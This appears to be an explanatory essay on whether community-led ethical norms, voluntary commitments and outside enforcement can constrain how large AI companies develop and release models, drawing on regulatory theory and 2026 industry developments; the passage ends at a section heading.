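# Can community-led ethical norms shape AI development by large commercial firms?

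## What community norms for AI are and whom they would bind

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and the law covers only part of how they do it. For about a decade, researchers, company employees, professional societies and campaign groups have tried to cover some of the rest with ethical norms. These are shared rules about how AI ought to be developed, which people expect each other to follow and criticise or punish each other for breaking. People disagree about whether such norms can change how large commercial firms develop AI.

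Suppose AI researchers, including most staff at the leading companies, agree that nobody should release a new model before outside testers have finished examining it. One company has a model ready, but the testers need three more months, and waiting will cost the company three months of sales. Will the company wait even though no law requires it to?

### Norms, laws and company policies

A pattern of expectations makes the testing rule a norm, even before anyone writes it down. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), holds that people prefer to follow a rule when they believe both that others follow it and that others think it ought to be followed. People who lose either belief tend to stop conforming. So a lab director who would gladly wait for the testers may stop waiting once she decides that her rivals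 don't, and she may be wrong about them. In one survey that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, every landlord said he would rent to an unmarried couple, but the same landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would. AI companies could similarly underestimate each other's willingness to wait for testing, though it is less certain that they are privately willing.

A legislature can pass or repeal a law on a given day, and courts will enforce it whatever the community expects, but nobody can change a norm that way. A company's private policy also differs from a norm, because management writes it, can rewrite it next quarter, and applies it only to the company's own people. In *Rob Reich* (2022), an interview with Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, the political philosopher Rob Reich argued that one company's code achieves little unless it spreads to the whole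 industry or profession, because the bad practice carries on elsewhere.

A norm is community-led if it starts with researchers, employees, professional bodies, users or civil society rather than with a government or a single firm. A testing rule that came out of a researchers' workshop would be community-led, even if companies later signed up to it.

Self-regulation means rules that an industry or firm writes and enforces for itself. Under co-regulation, industry still writes most of the rules, but a public authority requires, supervises or enforces them. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) defines co-regulation more strictly, requiring a legislative act that sets the objectives and entrusts recognised parties with reaching them. The same agreement excludes both methods where "fundamental rights or important political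 options are at stake", which, read literally, would exclude a good deal of AI. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a literature review for the British government, found that scholars and practitioners apply the two terms inconsistently, and borrowed a five-step scale instead. The testing rule in the example belongs at the weak end of that scale, among "tacit" schemes, which have no statutory backing and little explicit role for the state.

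A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. One company can make such a promise alone, so a commitment can exist without a shared norm.

### Who the community is and what it can withhold

Norms usually need sanctions, meaning penalties for firms that break them. The AI community cannot fine anyone, but it can withhold things that firms want, which vary a good deal from group to group.

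Academics can refuse to collaborate and can steer their students towards other employers. Conference organisers and journal editors can reject papers and cancel invitations. Such sanctions have had real force in biology. Reich recalls that after biomedical scientists adopted a moratorium on editing human embryos, a researcher who did it anyway lost his invitations to professional meetings and could not find a journal to publish his work. The Chinese government also imprisoned him, a penalty that a scientific community cannot impose. When Reich asked in 2022 whether anyone could name an AI scientist ostracised over a model, almost no one could. Companies are also harder to sanction this way, because a firm selling a product can manage without a conference slot.

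Professional societies such as the Association for Computing Machinery have published statements on AI ethics and can expel members. But nobody needs to be a member to train a model, whereas a British doctor needs the General Medical Council's licence to practise. McEntaggart and colleagues record that even the General Medical Council has faced criticism for giving doctors too much autonomy.

Employees can refuse a task or leave, and in a field with few specialists this is probably the community's strongest source of leverage. Open-source developers, who write software that anyone may use, can stop maintaining it or put restrictive terms on later versions, but they can't easily take back what they have already released. Civil-society groups can give or withhold publicity, and users can choose whose products to use. In the release example, a campaign that persuaded business customers not to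 buy untested models would directly affect the company's sales, which a critical open letter would not.

### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, followed by Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Google can pay for its models with money from its established advertising and cloud businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no such businesses, sell subscriptions and metered access to their models and raise the rest from investors, largely to pay for compute, the computing power used to train and run models.

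OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), and the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Its adjusted losses were widening, however (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). By December its management reportedly wanted employees to work on short-term revenue instead of a larger user base (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026). Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on October 26. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026).

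These figures allow a rough estimate of what the wait in the example would cost. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's growth to demand for its latest software, and a rise of nearly 50% to $10 billion is an increase of a little over $3 billion from the previous quarter. If a three-month delay had eliminated all of that growth, it would have cost about $3 billion. This probably overstates lost sales, since some customers would have bought later, but it leaves out how investors might react to a flat quarter.

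### From statements of principle to audited codes

Norms reach companies through several kinds of instrument, and some ask much more of a company than others.

Statements of principle are the least strict norms. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing it committed them only to an opinion. The company in the example could sign a similar statement that testing matters and still go ahead with an early release.

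Conferences, journals and funders also set norms by attaching conditions to publication or funding. Stanford's AI institute, for instance, has piloted an ethics review that researchers must complete when applying for its grants. Such a rule binds anyone who needs the grant, which means academics far more than companies.

A company framework is more specific. The main type is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It might include a commitment such as "we will not release before testing is complete". But the company writes the framework, judges its own compliance, and can change the text. Paying for an independent judge does not fully solve this problem. Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, notes that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook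 and Instagram, is legally separate from Meta but funded by it.

In a joint pledge, such as the 2026 White House accord, several companies make the same promise. This appeals to companies because it gives each signatory some assurance about the others. Each still has reason to worry about free riders, firms that benefit from others keeping a norm but don't keep it themselves. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, studied 23 schemes in *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015). The study describes how a firm outside a scheme avoids the cost of complying and may also escape the regulation that the scheme has helped to avert.

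The strictest instrument is the audited code, under which an outsider checks compliance and a breach carries a penalty. In the OECD's examples from financial services, firms may have to join a scheme to get an operating licence and can lose it for breaking the rules, which makes the scheme co-regulation rather than self-regulation. An AI company under such a code would have to show an auditor that the testers had finished.

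A rule can move up this scale over time, since governments sometimes turn an industry's informal rules into statute. Wong sees a danger in this, because the wording may have served corporate goals from the start and no elected body helped write it. But the chance that a voluntary norm will become law is also a reason to draft it carefully.

### The Asilomar principles and the documents that followed

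AI's best-known statement of principle came out of a January 2017 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, invited researchers and executives. There were 150 participants, according to IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended.

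The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers and attendees developed the principles. Before the meeting, the organisers collected views from existing reports, condensed them into a list, surveyed the attendees and revised the list heavily. At the meeting, small groups reworked the principles, sometimes producing competing versions of the same one. A final survey measured support for each version, and the organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

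People from companies took part throughout, and the present heads of all three leading developers were at the meeting that produced the principles. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, then a research scientist there and now the head of Anthropic. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke on a panel.

The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) comes closest to the release example: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The principles name no standard, tester or penalty, so a company could read this as an instruction to wait for the testers, or it could decide that its own tests were good enough. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, an article for the same institute, Conn (2017) acknowledged the opposing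 pressure, writing that AI builders have "plenty of incentive to race to be first".

In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) find many of the principles vague. For example, the one on privacy gives people control over data they generate but does not cover data that others collect about them. They also argue that an invitation-only meeting let the people who develop the technology set the terms for everybody else. That is a fair description of who was invited. The vagueness may also have a simpler cause, since wording that has to satisfy nine in ten of a group of rival executives, academics and ethicists tends to be general. In its open letter of March 2023, the institute itself quoted the principle that advanced AI calls for planning with "commensurate care", complained that such planning was not happening, and asked AI labs to pause the training of their largest models for six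 months.

Many other organisations were writing principles in these years. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for every such document they could find and analysed 84, of which 88% had appeared after 2016. The survey is now history, but it remains a good picture of that wave. Five themes each turned up in more than half of the documents:

| Theme | Documents (of 84) |
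|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

No theme appeared in all 84 documents, and they agreed less on details than on headings. On transparency, data-protection offices and non-profits were the main groups proposing audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. The dispute in the release example is entirely about this difference. Jobin and colleagues also found it unclear who should enforce the guidelines.

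Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents, more than any other type of organisation. Universities, non-profits, professional societies, research bodies and unions together issued 26, a little under a third. Only five documents addressed the private sector specifically, while 24 addressed the issuer's own members or staff. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) compared five surveys of AI principles.

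### Three tests

A norm works on a company only if the company adopts it, follows it, and keeps it even when that means losing money or market position. McEntaggart and colleagues distinguish the first two conditions, insisting that why firms join a voluntary scheme and why they comply with it are different questions. The OECD likewise separates coverage and the strength of the commitments from adherence and from the consequences of a breach.

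Signing a document passes only the first test. It is public but requires almost nothing of a firm on the day, and the OECD warns that drafters may have to weaken a scheme to win industry support, so a long list of signatures can even be a sign of weak terms. Adoption still matters, because a scheme that few firms join fails whatever its other merits, and a signature gives employees and journalists a written commitment to quote back at the company later.

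The second test is whether the company gave testers access and waited for their results. The third is whether it does so when waiting would put it at a disadvantage. A company whose model needs three more months of engineering anyway can wait for the testers, and so follow the norm, without giving anything up. Its conduct becomes informative when the model is finished, a rival's is already on sale and the testers ask for more time. Such occasions are rare, and outsiders may never learn of them, so there is much less evidence on the third test than on the first.

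## Three views on whether such norms can work

There is so little evidence on the third test that people argue mostly from what they expect of companies in general. The self-governance view is that firms and the AI community can set and keep effective norms without legal compulsion. Sceptics think commercial firms drop voluntary norms whenever these seriously conflict with profit or competition. The outside-enforcement view is that norms hold when someone other than the firm, such as a state, insurer, customer or union, can punish a breach.

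These views overlap more than their labels suggest. Sceptics doubt only that voluntary norms will work, and most of those discussed below accept outside enforcement as the remedy. Defenders of self-governance rarely want companies left entirely alone.

### The self-governance view

The argument usually begins with governments' weaknesses. In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, the transcript of a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference, Leung (2019) accepts the usual case for leaving governance to states: they have legitimate authority, only they can pass laws, and they have a mandate to provide public goods that nobody else will pay for. But she thinks they are poorly equipped to lead while a technology is still taking shape. Laws, she argues, are written as if the technology were fixed, but it keeps changing. Governments also employ few people who can judge where AI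 is heading, so they tend to either clamp down early out of fear or act too late. Their authority also stops at the border, while the companies sell worldwide.

Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, makes a similar case about legislation. According to City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, he argues that legislation moves slowly, political coalitions break up and technical definitions become outdated, so regulators swing between doing too much and too little. The magazine adds that about fifty years passed between the Wright brothers' first flight and the law that created the US Federal Aviation Administration. A statute that prescribed particular tests for AI models might be out of date by the time it took effect, whereas the testers and companies in the release example could revise a shared rule in weeks.

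On this view, companies have advantages that governments lack. Leung points out that company staff see new capabilities as they emerge and can adapt the rules to them, and that large firms already manage supply chains, staff and customers across many countries.

Companies need a motive for restraint as well as the ability to exercise it. Leung assumes only that they pursue profit, not that they are kind, and argues that profit can favour restraint. Badly designed regulation is expensive; biotechnology firms, for example, have lost money to blanket bans, export controls and litigation. A firm can try to avoid such rules by doing in advance roughly what a sensible regulator would ask for. A company that offends the public may also lose customers and employees. Leung adds that companies depend on stable societies and working markets, so one that thinks far enough ahead has its own reasons to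 avoid an AI catastrophe.

That explains why a firm might restrain itself, but a norm also requires firms to restrain each other. The usual explanation for why they would is that they share a reputation. Voters and legislators don't distinguish very carefully between AI companies, and a law passed after one company's accident would apply to all of them. City Journal describes how opposition to data centres has absorbed many anxieties about AI, whatever their source. If one company's careless release could lead to a licensing law that also binds its rivals, the rivals have a reason to press that company to wait for the testers, and to agree on a standard that makes the pressure legitimate. Gavoor argues that effective self-regulation is "economically rational rather than merely aspirational" because it reduces the threat of outside regulation. He also thinks a codified industry standard could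 help the federal government override conflicting state laws, so companies wouldn't have to follow many different rules. City Journal concedes that collaboration is the biggest hurdle, since AI companies are used to competing.

Defenders can also point to existing norms. According to Leung, DNA synthesis companies began screening orders for customers with malicious purposes before the US government asked them to, and the government adopted the practice a couple of years later. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, describe industry consortia as key to better safety in aviation and nuclear power.

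Rob Reich's version concerns the profession more than the firm. In an interview with Stanford HAI, he compared AI science to a "late-stage teenager", newly powerful and not yet able to govern itself. The comparison is critical but fairly hopeful, because it attributes the lack of norms to the field's youth. Computer science is only about seventy years old, and its graduates became socially powerful only in the 2000s. Reich thinks the most prominent AI scientists should speak out first, as the biochemist Jennifer Doudna did over CRISPR, the gene-editing tool she helped invent. Institutions such as review boards can then turn their concern into routine practice. He would like AI scientists to check how a model might harm marginalised groups before releasing it, and to get people's consent before scraping their personal data from the internet. He argues that society needs such norms all the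 more because innovation outpaces law.

The most recent examples are from this autumn. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a path towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, though one that left questions open. In December, several leading developers agreed to ten principles on responsible development, drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit. This was faster than most legislatures work, as the negotiations had begun only two months earlier, according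 to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

Some defenders of voluntary norms also distrust government enforcement. Londono (2026) argued in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression. Someone who accepts this might prefer an imperfect voluntary norm to an enforcer who could use that power to punish a company for its politics.

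Neither Leung nor Reich thinks companies or professions can manage alone. Reich also wants outside auditors and mandatory impact assessments. Leung says companies should lead, but that independent organisations are often needed to monitor compliance. When a questioner asked about protests by Google engineers, she replied that some companies plausibly care about ethics while others don't, and "can get away with it".

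### The sceptical view

Reich looks to medicine for a model, but Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, is much less hopeful that the model can work for AI. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he notes that published AI principles had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics, which tell doctors to respect patients' choices, do good, avoid harm and act justly. He argues that four conditions make those principles effective in medicine, and that AI development lacks all four.

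Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health. Law and professional codes reinforce it with fiduciary duties, which are obligations to put someone else's interests first. An AI developer has no equivalent of a patient. The people a system affects are often not its buyers, as when an insurer uses a model to assess applicants, and the developer's main fiduciary duty is to shareholders. Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals face commercial pressure too, but they do so within a strict regulatory framework that protects patients.

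Medicine has also spent centuries working out what its principles require, often in response to terrible abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. As a result, doctors have a detailed account of good conduct. AI developers come from many disciplines, often never meet the people their systems harm, and rarely have sole responsibility for any decision. Mittelstadt found the codes of their two largest professional associations short and theoretical by comparison.

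AI developers also lack proven methods for turning principles into practice. A doctor deciding on a treatment rarely reasons from "do no harm". She follows hospital policy and precedent, and can take a hard case to an ethics committee. Developers have to work out for themselves what "fairness" requires of a particular system, and reasonable people mean incompatible things by the word. Agreement on a principle can therefore hide disagreement about what it requires. Two lab directors might both sincerely endorse "adequate testing" when one means three weeks and the other three months.

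Finally, medicine can punish doctors through malpractice suits and through licensing, which AI's professional societies lack. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

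Sceptics think weak norms can do harm, not just fail, because even a code with no enforceable obligations improves a company's reputation and gives lawmakers a reason to delay regulation. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) discusses this as "ethics washing", a term he credits to Chris Marsden. It means displaying a concern for ethics to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. Wagner recalls a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, for which she blamed the British government.

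Wagner thinks governments do this too. The European Commission proposed to develop AI ethics guidelines from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and he asks why it did not simply call on technology companies to respect those rights. Once an official has recast a right as an ethical guideline, a person cannot take a company to court for violating that right.

Linda Griffin, a vice-president at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued that self-regulation had already failed on the internet. *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (Griffin, 2023) responded to the voluntary commitments that seven companies had just made to the Biden White House. She wrote that private companies had spent decades ignoring rules they had written for themselves, and that a promise without penalties or a watchdog was only a "handshake agreement". She also objected that academics and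 civil-society groups had played very little part in shaping the commitments.

Some of the sceptics are former insiders. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's non-profit board, which was supposed to put the company's mission before its profits, and voted in 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within days. In *The Economist* in May 2024, they concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI, told a congressional hearing that he had lost faith in the company to make responsible decisions on its own and that the same incentives to deploy quickly "apply to the entire industry", TechTarget reported. Their argument applies even if AI executives are sincere, because sincere executives still face pressure from investors and rivals.

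Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six approaches to governing AI against six requirements from political theory, such as accountability and public justification. He judged the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies to be failing on four requirements, the worst result of the six approaches, mainly because the companies judge themselves. He stresses that the ratings are his alone. But Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, independently makes much the same criticism of the September accord, which in his view leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight.

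The sceptical view is careless when it treats everything a company does in the name of ethics as public relations. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, objects that this rejects moral philosophy along with the corporate misuse of it. She understands ethics as a form of inquiry that helps people compare policies, and its conclusions can count against self-regulation as easily as for it. Calling a company's ethics board a sham is itself an ethical judgement. Blanket dismissal also ignores that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics, as Taylor and Dencik (2020) found in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* after interviewing activists, scholars and people in industry.

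To distinguish serious efforts from the rest, Wagner asks for early and regular involvement of outsiders, independent oversight, openness about how the company reached its decisions, and a stable list of standards with reasons for choosing them. The company must not offer ethics as a substitute for rights, and it should state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. A company whose testers are independent and publish their findings would satisfy some of these criteria, unless it replaced the testers whenever it disliked their results.

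### The outside-enforcement view

People who hold this view agree with the sceptics that companies tend to abandon their promises under commercial pressure, and with Leung that legislators don't know enough to write good technical rules. They therefore want the AI community and the companies to define adequate testing, and someone outside the company to make skipping it expensive.

The outsider could be an insurer that refuses to cover an untested model, or a large customer that writes the testing rule into its contracts. But most of the theory concerns public regulators, and much of it comes from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. In 1982, he proposed "enforced self-regulation". The collection *Regulatory Theory* summarises this as giving businesses a significant role while the state sets norms, monitors and enforces.

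Ten years later, in the book *Responsive Regulation*, Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres described how a regulator might enforce rules without constantly fighting the companies it regulates. They drew the regulator's options as a pyramid. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) lists its steps, which would apply to the release example roughly as follows:

1. **Persuasion.** An official hears that the company plans to release its model before the testers have finished, explains what the testing is for, and asks it to wait.
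2. **Warning letter.** The company goes ahead with its preparations, and the regulator formally tells it what will happen if it releases the model.
3. **Civil penalty.** The company releases the model anyway and has to pay a fine.
4. **Criminal penalty.** The company does the same with its next model, and prosecutors bring charges.
5. **Loss of licence.** Nothing else has worked, and the regulator bars the company from releasing models at all.

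The base of the pyramid is wide because regulators use the mild steps most often. John Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, recommends starting with the cheaper and less coercive strategies and moving up only when they fail. He argues that companies cooperate at the bottom because they can see that the regulator can escalate to the top. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, applies the same reasoning to tax. Taxpayers know that the authority has coercive powers, and if they regard it as legitimate, most comply after persuasion and education alone.

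The upper steps matter when early release is very profitable. Suppose that releasing three months early is worth $3 billion to the company, the rough figure from the earlier estimate, and that the company sees an even chance of being caught and fined. Any fine below $6 billion then leaves early release more profitable, and a polite request from an official is unlikely to change that. But a regulator whose only penalty is closing the company also has trouble, because nobody will believe it would close a leading AI developer over a late test report. The intermediate steps give the regulator threats it could plausibly carry out.

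In this scheme, a community norm supplies the content of the request at the bottom of the pyramid. A company finds it harder to call that request unreasonable when its own researchers helped write the standard. Employees may also be the only people who know that someone has cut testing short. Saunders asked Congress for whistleblower protection and for testing before and after deployment. Most of the pyramid's upper steps don't yet exist for American AI developers. Duball reports that the September accord keeps the country on a course of self-regulation.

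Anthropic, one of those developers, now supports binding rules after years of asking for less. Its chief executive, Amodei, explained why in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He starts from two standard worries about regulation. Regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law could easily have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real risks. So the company supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Legislators could use these disclosures to write more precise rules later.

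Amodei thinks the time has come for more precise rules, mainly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview. He compares advanced AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before entering service. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release. He would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which partly addresses Londono's worry.

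The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei calls the second option a "regulatory markets" approach. Under this approach, as Hadfield and Clark (2026) explain in *Regulatory Markets*, governments decide what regulation should achieve, and market forces and industry research produce the technical methods for achieving it.

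*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all support independent testing and a US-led body, but disagree about Washington's role in it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American stockbrokers. City Journal cites FINRA as an example of self-regulation, while Lawfare recommends it as a federally supervised organisation that could solve AI's collective action problem, in which each company would accept a burden only if its rivals had to bear it too. FINRA is a form of co-regulation, so people who disagree about self-regulation in principle may agree more than they seem to about institutions.

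The main objection to outside enforcement is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules or the regulator meant to restrain it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, sees signs of this in how the companies ask for regulation. In the institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, she notes that OpenAI's requests always came with a qualifier, such as a capability threshold, that excluded everything it was already selling. She thinks companies support narrow rules to pre-empt bolder ones.

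Amodei's proposal also has a threshold, and its four risks leave out privacy and discrimination. He could answer that the narrow scope is meant to prevent arbitrary government decisions, and that a compute threshold spares small competitors, whom incumbents are often accused of trying to regulate out of business. But his own position invites suspicion, because limits on the pace of development tend to favor whichever company is ahead. When he called for slower development in a further essay in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

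Defenders of outside enforcement can reply that capture is even easier without a regulator. Rost observes that voluntary commitments leave no external body to capture, because the companies already control the whole process. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted civil society to join business and the state in developing and carrying out regulation, so that officials would not hear from the industry alone.

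### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about who has leverage over the companies. Leung's argument works only if customers, employees and the public can do a company harm that outweighs what it gains by breaking a norm. Mittelstadt doubts that they can do so for long. He argues that reputational damage lasts only as long as people remember what caused it, and that employees who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences. If he is right, a company might reasonably decide to wait for the criticism to pass, unless its critics control something it can't replace.

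A company could also try to bind itself by giving someone inside it the power to overrule its investors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) calls such people guardians and sets out the standard critique of them. The critique is that "benefit society" is too open-ended a goal for a company to reward anyone for meeting it, so guardians have little incentive to resist investors when the company needs to raise money. If some arrangement solved this problem, the sceptical view would be much weaker, and regulators would have less to do.

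Two obstacles to cooperation between rivals are easy to confuse. The first is that each company may be willing to wait for the testers but unsure that the others will. Audits that all the companies can see might then be enough to reassure them. The second is that each company may prefer to free-ride by releasing early while the others wait. Audits would then only document the breach, and the norm would need a penalty behind it. The shared-reputation argument depends on companies valuing the industry's good name more than a lead over their competitors.

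All sides appeal to the record, but they partly disagree about what counts as evidence. Defenders of self-governance cite DNA screening, and sceptics cite social media. But Gavoor himself says self-regulation works because companies want to avoid legislation. If a company follows a norm because a government is threatening to legislate, he can count that as a success for self-regulation, while supporters of outside enforcement can credit the threat. The third test is therefore most informative when no government is threatening to act.

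## How control of compute, money and talent shifts influence to large firms

To influence a company that releases its model before the testers have finished, the people who object need to control something the company wants. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. That dependence grows with how much the other wants what the first controls, and shrinks if it can get the same thing elsewhere. A professor achieves nothing by refusing a company the use of her department's computers, because the company has far better ones. An engineer who can train a large model, and whom two rivals would hire immediately, has much more power over the company.

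Universities used to have more of what AI research needs. The figures in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, from a Washington think tank, stop at 2022 and are now history, but they cover the years when this changed:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs going to companies | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
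| Largest AI models made by companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which a company, alone or with a university, had the best model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

So companies took over nearly all the large models while most papers still had no company author. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models released in 2025, of which companies made 87, companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 of them. The research group Epoch AI hand-picks models that set technical records, have historical significance or are highly cited, so the list could easily miss a university's small specialised model.

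### Compute and money

Outsiders have almost no control over compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data miss some owners. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic share. In November its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2, which belongs to xAI's parent company SpaceX, could draw about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene about 824. Any of these power estimates could be off by a factor of 1.4, so the ranking is uncertain.

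The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, doubling roughly every nine months. A university that increased its chip purchases by half every year would still fall further behind.

Two of the three leading developers, however, rent their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million, but that both own very little of this hardware. The suppliers could enforce a testing norm quite effectively by writing it into their rental contracts, but they have little reason to, since a customer that slows down may rent less. Some suppliers also compete with their customers. Google sells its own models and rents chips to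 Anthropic, which also uses part of Colossus 2, a data center owned by xAI's parent that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* entry lists at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If such a supplier insisted on three more months of testing, the customer would suspect it of trying to delay a competitor.

Much of the world's compute remains outside the leading developers' control. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably had under half. Outsiders could rent some of the rest if they had the money.

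Community groups don't have nearly as much money as large firms. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). These totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. SpaceX plans to spend up to $88 billion more.

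The spending has made the companies more dependent on investors. Of these five, only Microsoft generated more cash from operations in the third quarter than it spent on capital investment (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Investors usually withdraw their money over poor returns, and skipping a safety test improves returns in the short run.

### Data and skilled staff

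Control of data is more divided. Companies with popular products collect data from their users that no university can match. Brookings cites the 100 billion messages WhatsApp users sent each day in 2020, but this is a poor example because WhatsApp encrypts private messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. But companies also train on enormous amounts of text that other people wrote. They might need these writers less if AI-generated text could replace human writing, but Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that it fully can in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

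Writers and website owners therefore control something that AI companies need, but each of them controls very little of it. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so an author who withdrew a 100,000-word book would remove roughly one part in a hundred million. She would have to persuade a great many others to withdraw their books before any company noticed.

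Skilled staff are scarce, and they can leave. Brookings reports that companies' hiring of AI professors from American universities has risen eightfold since 2006. The movement of researchers into companies has taken many potential critics out of universities, but it has also put people who hold the community's norms in charge of the work those norms cover. Employees have sometimes used that position to pressure their companies through petitions and resignations.

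AI researchers' leverage over their employers may not last. Epoch AI found in its *Data Insights* that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, has recently doubled about every month. If agents come to do most of the engineering, a company could lose a dissenting team with little delay to its work. But the few people who direct the agents may become harder to replace, at least for a while.

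### Publication and reputation

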